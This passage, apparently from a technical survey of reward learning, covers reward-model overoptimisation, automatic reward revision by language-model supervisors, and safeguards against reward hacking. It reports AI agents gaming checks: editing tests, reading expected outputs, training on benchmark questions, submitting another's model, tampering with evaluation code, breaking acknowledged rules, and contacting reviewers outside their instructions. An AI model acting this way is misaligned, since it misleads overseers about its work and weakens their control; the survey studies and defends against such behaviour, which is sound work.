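A newer law, from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), includes the number of comparisons, M. Performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the divergence the policy is allowed. Beyond a certain K, further optimisation brings no gain without more comparisons. Increasing M from 10,000 to 100 million doubles log M, but raises this performance ceiling by only about 41%.

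### Refreshing the reward model

Developers can instead update the reward model as the policy changes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds, each time collecting comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Overoptimisation decreased but did not disappear, and most methods improved little after the third round.

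Keeping all the old comparisons and restarting from the original policy each round gave the best results. Keeping the comparisons gave the reward model four times as much data by the last round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. In one version, the average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Improving the reward may therefore not help a policy that has already learned to exploit a bad one.

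Ackermann and colleagues refreshed the reward model without new labels. They gave old comparisons more weight if the current policy was likelier to produce both answers, and retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. In a summarisation task, with a 1-billion-parameter policy and three seeds, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%. A separate test with one seed gives some idea of the cause:

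| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| Value function reset at each stage | 60.0% |
| Old reward model, new reference for the KL penalty | 67.5% |
| Refreshed reward model, two stages | 68.6% |
| Refreshed reward model, three stages | 71.7% |

PPO normally penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model. The third version measures that distance from the latest policy instead, which lets the policy move further. This change accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained, leaving about four points for the new reward model.

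The reweighting was also very mild. The method raised each weight to the power of 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times more likely would count only about 1.4% more. Retraining may have helped mainly because each new reward model makes slightly different errors, which would stop the policy from exploiting one set of errors for long. Retraining on the same comparisons without weights would test this.

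*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updated a reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the system requested a judgement on the pair whose outcome was most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched a method that used 200,000 comparisons collected in advance. At a minute per comparison, that would save about 3,000 hours of human work. However, the judgements came from a simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and real people may be less consistent. The projected thousandfold saving at a million comparisons is an extrapolation well beyond the data.

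Earlier methods of this kind collapsed partway through training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. For example, if an answer has a 70% chance of beating another, the signals for the two are normally +0.2 and −0.2. Adding 0.05 changes them to +0.25 and −0.15.

Some other systems save labels without correcting for the policy's drift. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on 15% of the human labels, then used it to label the remaining data, keeping only its confident judgements. The resulting model did about as well as one trained on all the labels, but this process ends before policy training begins. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) addresses drift by recalibrating its reward model on human-labelled data at every iteration before using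 it.

### Restoring accuracy or restarting progress

Refreshing a learned reward model during training is meant to make it predict the same human judgements more accurately, while revising a reward function is meant to help a stalled learner improve again. A revision may therefore change a reward that was accurate all along, such as the sparse one in the key-and-door grid.

A supervisor can collect fresh human comparisons of the policy's latest answers to decide whether to refresh the reward model or revise the reward. Suppose the reward model agreed with 75% of 200 comparisons at the start and agrees with 55% of 200 now. The drop is about four standard errors, so the model needs refreshing. If agreement is still high but the scores have saturated, the same comparisons can show whether people still see quality differences that a revised reward could capture.

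Training can stagnate because a learned reward model has become inaccurate. Ackermann and colleagues showed this in a small illustrative problem, where ordinary training stalled and retraining the reward model restarted progress. But retraining can also make a run that looked healthy appear to get worse, because the new model stops rewarding an exploit. A supervisor that monitors only the reward model's score might then wrongly undo the correction.

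### Checking and repeating a supervised run

A supervisor needs a task criterion that it can measure throughout training, separately from the training reward. If the supervisor changes weights or writes code, people can read each version of the reward. They also need to know when each version took effect, because the learner's behaviour may reflect a term that the supervisor removed long ago.

Researchers can repeat such a run in two ways. They can replay the recorded rewards at the same steps, which tests that particular sequence of rewards. But a new learner may not be stuck at the step where the original one was, so a change that helped the first learner may harm the second. They can also run the supervisor again and let it respond to the new learner, which tests the method, although a language model may write quite different rewards the second time.

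A useful record of a training run includes every reward function, the step at which it took effect, the measurements that triggered it, and the exact model and prompt that produced it. Training a new learner from scratch on the final reward would show whether that reward works by itself or only after the earlier ones.

### The argument for automatic revision

The case for letting a supervisor change the reward depends on four premises:

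1. The reward is causing the stall.
2. The supervisor can tell that it is.
3. The supervisor's change helps more than leaving the reward alone.
4. The learner still pursues the original goal afterwards.

If the four premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%. In practice they are not independent, and some are easier to test than others.

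The reward was only part of the reason Verma's search agent stalled, because the agent also had too few turns to finish its work. If the same reward works with another seed, a fresh network or a longer run, keeping it fixed is the better choice. If the policy now behaves in ways that a reward model's training data doesn't cover, updating that model is more direct than adding new reward terms.

Frequent checks on whether the policy is improving are practical when a simulator can count successes, but they take a lot of work when people have to judge the results. With 1,000 comparisons per check, a rise in the win rate from 50% to 55% between checks is only a little more than two standard errors. Twenty checks would need 20,000 comparisons, about as many as Asghari and colleagues used to train their whole system. When only people can judge the results, those comparisons may be more useful for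 updating a learned reward model. If even occasional measurement is impractical, a fixed reward at least avoids changes based on noise.

A fixed reward is preferable if someone has already shown that it works for the same task and a similar algorithm. The hand-designed reward, for example, worked on DoorKey-8×8 but not on KeyCorridor. A learned reward is preferable if new human comparisons improve the policy more than rewriting the reward does for the same cost.

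A fixed reward is safer when the exact rule matters, such as when a safety reviewer has approved it. Potential-based shaping can preserve a known task reward, but published guarantees can be wrong. Bahrpeyma describes a 2015 method that turned arbitrary advice into a changing potential and was claimed to leave the best policy unchanged. Work from 2020 onward showed that the method could change that policy, and the correction removed much of its practical benefit.

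When the goal exists only in people's judgements, there is no separate task reward, so proofs that shaping preserves the optimal policy for that reward do not apply. A learned reward is then the natural choice, provided developers keep checking it against new judgements.

A validation gate makes the argument less dependent on a correct diagnosis, because a wrong diagnosis then mostly just wastes a trial. But the gate checks only what the task criterion measures, so a revision that damages some other part of the goal can still pass.

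| | Fixed reward | Learned reward model | Reward revised by a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | A formula for the goal | Human comparisons, preferably of recent answers | A separate task criterion, measured throughout training |
| Who can check it | Anyone who reads code | People can test it on examples but not read its reasons | Anyone who reads code, if every version is available |
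| Main cost | Earlier attempts, often unreported | Human labels and retraining | Evaluations and trial runs |
| Typical failure | A local optimum, or a poor fit with another algorithm | Loss of accuracy as the policy changes | A false alarm, a harmful change or a changed goal |
| Repeating a run | Easy with a full description | Needs the same reward model and every update | Needs every reward and its timing, or a new run of the supervisor |
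| Best suited to | Tasks with a reward that already works | Goals that people recognise but cannot write down | Stalled runs with a measurable goal and affordable trials |

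## Reward hacking and control over the supervisor

In a supervised run, the learner can collect reward without doing the task, as the circling bicycle did. The supervisor can also raise its own measure of progress without improving anything, by making the reward easier to earn or by moving it away from what the designer wanted. When the supervisor does this, the learner may be doing exactly what the current reward encourages, so checking the learner's behaviour for tricks will not reveal the fault.

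### Ending a plateau by paying for partial success

Suppose a language model is learning to write programs. Each program is run on ten tests, and the reward is 1 for passing all ten and 0 otherwise. The model could write general solutions, which pass all ten tests 30% of the time and only two tests otherwise, or it could write programs that handle only common inputs and always pass eight tests. Training has settled on general solutions, and the average reward has long been flat at 0.30.

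The supervisor then replaces the reward with the share of tests passed:

| Kind of program | Old reward | New reward | Programs that pass every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| General solution | 0.30 | 0.44 | 30% |
| Common inputs only | 0 | 0.80 | 0% |

The average reward jumps from 0.30 to 0.44 before the model has learned anything. Training then shifts the model to the second kind of program, and the average rises to 0.80. A window test on the training reward would indicate that the plateau had ended, even though the share of working programs fell from 30% to zero.

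Scoring the same saved answers under both rules would show that the first jump came from the change of rule. The second rise reflects a real change in behaviour, so only the task criterion can show that it is for the worse.

Partial credit can be useful. It rescued the model learning the factory puzzles, though the researchers judged that run by full passes and later restored the all-or-nothing reward. Adding partial credit to the old reward is also safer than replacing the old reward with it. If a program earns 1 for passing every test plus w times the share of tests it passes, general solutions average 0.30 + 0.44w and the others average 0.80w, so general solutions score higher as long as w is below about 0.83.

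This can happen even if the supervisor does not intend to cheat. A language model that receives only the average reward and an instruction to restart progress would have good reason to conclude that its revision had worked.

### Six reward designers compared

Every automatic reward designer needs some measure for telling good rewards from bad ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, tested how well such systems raise that measure, then checked whether people would want the resulting behaviour. Its benchmark, BIRD, implements 14 published methods in shared software and compares six. All six revise rewards between training runs, rather than when a live run plateaus.

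Eureka and CARD are two of the six. A third, R\*, extends Eureka by recombining terms from earlier rewards and refitting their numbers. The other three differ mainly in how they search and what they use as feedback:

- Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, keep several separate populations of reward programs. A language model alters one program or combines two, and the result joins a population only if it scores at least that population's average.
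- Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange rewards in a tree and use the training results to decide which branch to extend. The language model can change a reward's structure or weights, borrow from high scorers elsewhere in the tree, or deliberately try something different.
- Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *RDA*, divide the instruction into subtasks and have a vision-language model watch videos of the trained policy. The model scores each subtask and explains what went wrong.

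Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for every method. Each method except CARD generated eight rewards in each of five rounds and trained a policy under each reward, for a total of 40 policies per search. CARD trained only four policies per search because it trains one candidate at a time. The 21 simulated tasks covered robot arms, simple moving bodies, robots that assist a patient, and a humanoid that walks or crawls.

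REvolve did best on every group of tasks except the humanoid ones, where RDA was ahead. Otherwise no method consistently beat the others. CARD did worse, but by less than would be expected given that it had a tenth of the training. The original REvolve ranks policies by human votes, but the benchmark used each task's reference reward, or the success signal for the robot arm tasks. The result therefore supports REvolve's search method but does not test the value of human votes.

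Of the 30 design choices, which the researchers switched on separately within Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks, the four that clearly helped were:

- keeping the policy checkpoint that earned the most under its own reward;
- summarising the feedback;
- ranking rewards by task success;
- giving the language model four turns of history.

If none of the 30 had any effect, chance alone would still produce about 0.75 clear benefits on average at the 95% level. Four of them showed a clear benefit, which is well above that, though one of the four could be luck.

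The researchers then developed two simple recipes through a small search, starting from RDA and trying 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks that the earlier methods had not solved reliably. The last configuration, ERA-U, adds five things to RDA. The language model describes its design before writing code. The system keeps each policy's best checkpoint, gives the video judge simulator readings, collects two continuous scores from the judge, and replaces the current best reward only when a new one beats it. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks rewards by the reference reward instead of the judge's rating.

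ERA-S ranked first across the 21 tasks and ERA-U second, and both kept their ranks when the researchers left out every task used in development. ERA-U's lead over REvolve is doubtful, because the paper also describes ERA-U as ranking above every supervised method except REvolve. Most of the other configurations in the search used 24 to 30 policy trainings, while ERA-U used 40, so we cannot tell from the search which of the five changes mattered most.

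### High scores and strange behaviour

Two of the researchers then watched 257 video clips of trained policies and rated how fully each policy completed its task and how natural it looked. Of 67 humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Many of the humanoids flailed.

This shows that a high score does not guarantee normal walking, but not that high scores lead to strange movement. On the humanoid tasks, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, so one would expect roughly nine out of nine policies to be unnatural at any score. The better evidence against the reference rewards comes from two policies that the researchers scripted by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained policies, so better learning or search would not fix such a reward.

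An unnatural gait may not matter if the designer wanted only speed, but reward hacking is harder to dispute in the assistive tasks. In one, a robot had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. The policy scored well on the reference reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. That reward includes terms for contact force, but they were evidently too weak or badly shaped to prevent this.

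Of the 75 clips with high completion ratings across all tasks, only 11 looked very unnatural. The two raters are also authors, and they agreed much more on completion (rank correlation 0.83) than on naturalness (0.54).

People's completion ratings from video correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on the robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on the assistive tasks and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks. Contact force and forward speed are hard to judge from a video. The vision-language judge did about as well as people on weak policies, but on strong ones its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. A system that ranks rewards with such a judge therefore has a less reliable signal as its policies improve.

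The researchers think that searching over reward-design methods deserves a larger role, since a modest search beat many carefully reasoned ideas, including several of their own. But they also expect language models to widen the gap between score and intended behaviour as they improve, unless the objective or the feedback includes naturalness. During the study, people noticed that the video judge had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and that some task descriptions were inaccurate. The researchers therefore warn against accepting an automated change merely because it satisfies an evaluator whose inputs or judgements may be wrong.

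### Catching an exploit and repairing it

The same kind of system can also correct a reward that the learner has exploited. In one of RDA's tests, a humanoid had to push a package to a target with both hands. It soon succeeded every time, but it leaned on the package with its torso, which a supervisor given only the success rate would not have detected.

After RDA's video judge detected the weak hand contact, the language model changed the reward code to multiply the reward for moving the box by the smaller of the two hands' contact scores. A policy that pushes with one hand, with contact scores of 0.9 and 0.1, therefore earns only a tenth of that reward, whereas averaging the scores would give it half. Over several rounds, the policy's rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-designed reward. Another language model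 gave these ratings, so the improvement could partly reflect biases that the two models share, but a person can still check the purpose of the change by reading the revised line of code.

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) made such repairs during the learner's training. Their 4-billion-parameter model worked on 256 software repositories in which it could cheat, for example by editing the tests or reading a file of expected outputs. It could already cheat in some ways at the start because its earlier training data included 3,000 examples of hacking alongside 8,000 honest solutions.

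When the way a passing answer ran showed signs of an exploit, a larger model wrote a patch for that repository's test set-up. The patch took effect only if it met three conditions:

1. The task description and the scored tests stayed intact.
2. The exploit failed when the system ran it again.
3. Known honest solutions still passed.

This is a within-run revision, because the exploit earns full reward before the patch and nothing afterwards. Evidence of cheating triggers the revision, rather than a plateau. Without any defence, hacking rose sharply from about step 72 of 160, and because a successful hack earns full reward, a plateau test on the training reward would probably have indicated healthy progress.

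| Defence | Hacking, averaged over training | New tasks solved honestly in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| No reward for flagged answers | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Flagged answers left out of training | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair before training | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Both repair methods in the table copied each successful patch to similar repositories. Most of the improvement came from having any working defence. Repairing during training did five points better than repairing beforehand, but each set-up seems to have had only one training run, so the difference could be partly luck. A real advantage is plausible, though, because the repairs made beforehand missed two of the eight kinds of weakness, which affected 64 repositories, as the untrained model had not yet exploited them.

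Correct answers also falsely triggered 448 repair attempts. The second and third conditions together rejected all of them, because an acceptable patch would have had to fail one correct solution while passing others. Haiku had no such check when false hacking warnings led it to delete useful reward terms.

Some exploits don't require tampering. One task gave an input a and asked for the largest possible greatest common divisor of a XOR b and a AND b (both bitwise), where b is smaller than a. The visible tests used only a = 3 and a = 7, where the answer is 1, and the model learned to answer 1 for every number of the form 2ᵏ − 1, even though the right answer for a = 15 is 5. The repair system generated extra inputs, found that passing programs disagreed on them, and added tests. On 32 tasks with such sparse tests, this cut hacking from 22.3% to 2.1%.

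Late repair worked far less well. Lu and colleagues took a model that had already learned to cheat and trained it for 80 steps with repairs. Hacking on the training repositories fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps because the repairs blocked it, but the model still cheated 85.7% of the time on new repositories without them.

### What developers changed after finding hacks

Developers of large training systems report similar changes. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists six ways in which the reward for a coding agent failed to reflect its work. Before the developers added defences, the agent read the answer from the repository's history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4%. The developers then hid the history while the agent worked and withheld the tests until grading. Some faults did not involve cheating. In 2.5% of cases, the grader itself applied the reference solution,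 so the agent's work did not affect the grade.

Repairing the environment is sometimes not enough. According to *CheatBench* (2026), Anthropic returned one training run to an earlier point because of two habits the agents had picked up. They wrote to reviewers who appeared nowhere in their instructions, and they collected a reward for honesty by adding far too many disclaimers.

Testing the reward before training uses far fewer resources. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested its draft reward with deliberately bad answers and found three exploits, including a fluent explanation that contained no calculation. The paper notes that a bug in an analysis script can be fixed afterwards, but once the policy has discovered a bug in the reward, the exploit is in its weights. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) automates such tests by feeding a checker unusual inputs. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong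 Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses exploits that agents have found to guide repairs, and confirms that honest work can still pass. A supervisor could run tests like these on every reward it writes.

### Agents that run the training themselves

In *AutoRL*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a supervisor that comes close to the full revision loop. Four language-model agents monitor a live run, and a review starts when they detect anomalies, falling performance or stagnation. One explicit trigger is a set number of evaluations without a new best score. Three other agents then diagnose the problem separately, criticise each other's proposals and vote. A final agent decides whether to change the reward, the loss, the data or the training code.

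In one run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the agents produced 131 proposals and applied 20. A coding run lasted 14.7 days, and the system recovered from 11 failures in that time. Success on software tasks rose from 52.3% to 65.1%, but reward revisions were only some of the changes, so this gain does not show how much they helped.

AutoRL can test a proposed reward rule on stored answers, including past mistakes and cases that the old rule scored correctly. It does not train a separate copy before changing the main run, as LLM-ALSO's validation gate does. The three votes come from language models that may make the same mistakes, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges.

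An agent that trained a text-to-speech model shows how a stalled supervisor can drift. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Automate Reinforcement Learning for Text-to-Speech?*, let the agent design most of the training. When progress stopped, they pointed out the remaining bad recordings and left the solution to the agent. It surveyed published methods, started training a different part of the speech model and wrote a new reward. If u is an automatic estimate of how natural the speech sounds, on a five-point scale, one term of that reward was

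σ((u − 3)/0.15),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Raising u from 2.7 to 3.3 adds 0.76 to this term, while raising it from 3.3 to 3.9 adds only 0.12. The reward therefore concentrates on getting recordings past 3, which is also one of the limits that define a bad recording in the final evaluation.

The agent improved the model, cutting bad recordings from 13.4% to 6.1% as measured by separate evaluators hidden from the agent. But on Chinese speech, the score used in training overstated the gain on the hidden naturalness score by 43% to 56%. The size of the overstatement is uncertain because the two scores come from different models and may not have quite the same scale, but the agent's own score still made the gain look too large.

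Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found plainer cheating in *PostTrainBench*, where agents had ten hours on one GPU to improve a small language model's score on a chosen test. Their automatic judge flagged the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, most often, 12 times in 84 runs. Agents trained their models on test questions, sometimes after renaming the functions in them, and one submitted somebody else's finished model as its own. In an earlier version of the experiment, an agent edited the evaluation software to raise its score.

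These agents mostly used supervised fine-tuning, so their tampering usually involved data rather than rewards. They also date from early 2026 or before, so the rates may not describe current models. The study is still relevant because the agents had the same incentive as a supervisor whose success depends on a number it can influence.

### Matching safeguards to failures

No single safeguard covers both the learner and the supervisor, and each leaves something uncovered:

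| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task criterion the supervisor cannot edit | The supervisor redefines success | The criterion itself has a loophole |
| Held-out evaluation | Revisions suit only the measure used to choose them | The test leaks, or repeated use wears it out |
| Bounded edits | A new term outweighs the task | The repair needs a term outside the bounds |
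| Log of versions | Nobody can tell which reward taught a habit | A log prevents nothing by itself |
| Rollback | A bad reward has already changed the learner | The saved copy already has the habit |
| Human approval | The criterion omits something people care about | The reviewer cannot see what matters |

**A protected criterion.** The most basic safeguard is to keep the task criterion where the supervisor can read its results but not change its code. Merely instructing the supervisor to leave the criterion alone is less reliable, because agents can break rules they have acknowledged. One *PostTrainBench* agent noted after two and a half hours that it must not use a certain service to generate training data, but used it at about the seventh hour, perhaps because the rule was no longer in its working memory. AutoRL fixes the evaluation procedure and lets the researchers decide on new data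 sources, later budgets and any changes to the objectives.

A reward can be flawed even if nobody can edit it. The hopping humanoid, for example, would still score well on a walking reward that was protected from changes. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) tries to close more loopholes by checking how the agent did the work, using records that the agent cannot write. For example, an agent must not open other services' secrets while replacing a leaked password, and the reward is 1 only if the agent meets every such requirement.

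**Held-out evaluation.** Even a sound criterion becomes less reliable when the supervisor uses it to choose among many revisions. Suppose 20 revisions have no effect and each measurement has a standard error of two percentage points. The best of the 20 will appear to help by about 3.7 points on average, while a test the supervisor has not seen would show no gain on average. In the text-to-speech project, the rules against leaks covered the candidates but not the prompts, and the system that coordinated the agents pasted the held-out test set into the prompt for a few late candidates.

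Held-out checks on the learner's answers can take fairly little labelling. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the checker's reward rose while correctness fell. A correction based on accurate labels for only some of the answers reversed the trend. The same labels can reveal overoptimisation of a learned reward model.

One safeguard is to limit how the supervisor can edit the reward function. In the programming example, capping the weight of partial credit at 0.5 would have kept general solutions ahead, by 0.52 to 0.40. Limits work best when someone can calculate them like this, which requires knowing roughly how much reward the exploit would earn. They also restrict useful repairs. A supervisor that could only adjust existing weights could not have added RDA's requirement for contact with both hands.

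**Logs and rollback.** A reward revision can stay in effect after the supervisor's reason for making it no longer applies. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) warns that when a system keeps its own modifications, failures can persist and compound from one round to the next. AutoRL records every change, along with the step at which it took effect and the checkpoint it started from, which makes it possible to find the last version before a problem began.

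A rollback has to return to a checkpoint from before the hacking began, which is earlier than when somebody noticed it. It also has to restore the learner's parameters as well as the reward, because in the late-repair experiment the model still cheated on new tasks after a sound reward was restored. If hacking began at step 72 and the monitor caught it at step 100, a checkpoint from step 95 would be a bad place to restart because the learner was already hacking by then. Going back further discards more training, but rollback is the only one of these safeguards that removes behavior the learner has already acquired.

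**Human approval.** People can object to behaviour that no formula covers, but a reward whose results they approve in one setting can still produce poor results in another. In the original REvolve experiments, ten people each compared 20 pairs of videos per generation, and their votes decided which rewards survived. A new group then rated the resulting simulated driver at 1575 and a human driver at 1586, which implies a nearly even chance of either being preferred in a direct comparison. In heavier traffic, however, a new driver trained from scratch on the same reward lasted an average of 135 steps, while the human completed all 1,000.

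Reviewers also need the right evidence. Nobody could have told from the video of the scratching robot that the force was 3 kilonewtons, but a force reading beside the video would have shown it. Long records are also difficult to review. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), every language model tested as a monitor missed some reward hacks in research agents' transcripts, which had a median of 264 commands each. A person would struggle to read many of those transcripts, but could review each of the 20 changes that AutoRL applied in one run. For each change, the reviewer could compare the old and new reward code, compare the scores that both versions give the same saved answers, and look at a few examples of the learner's current behaviour.
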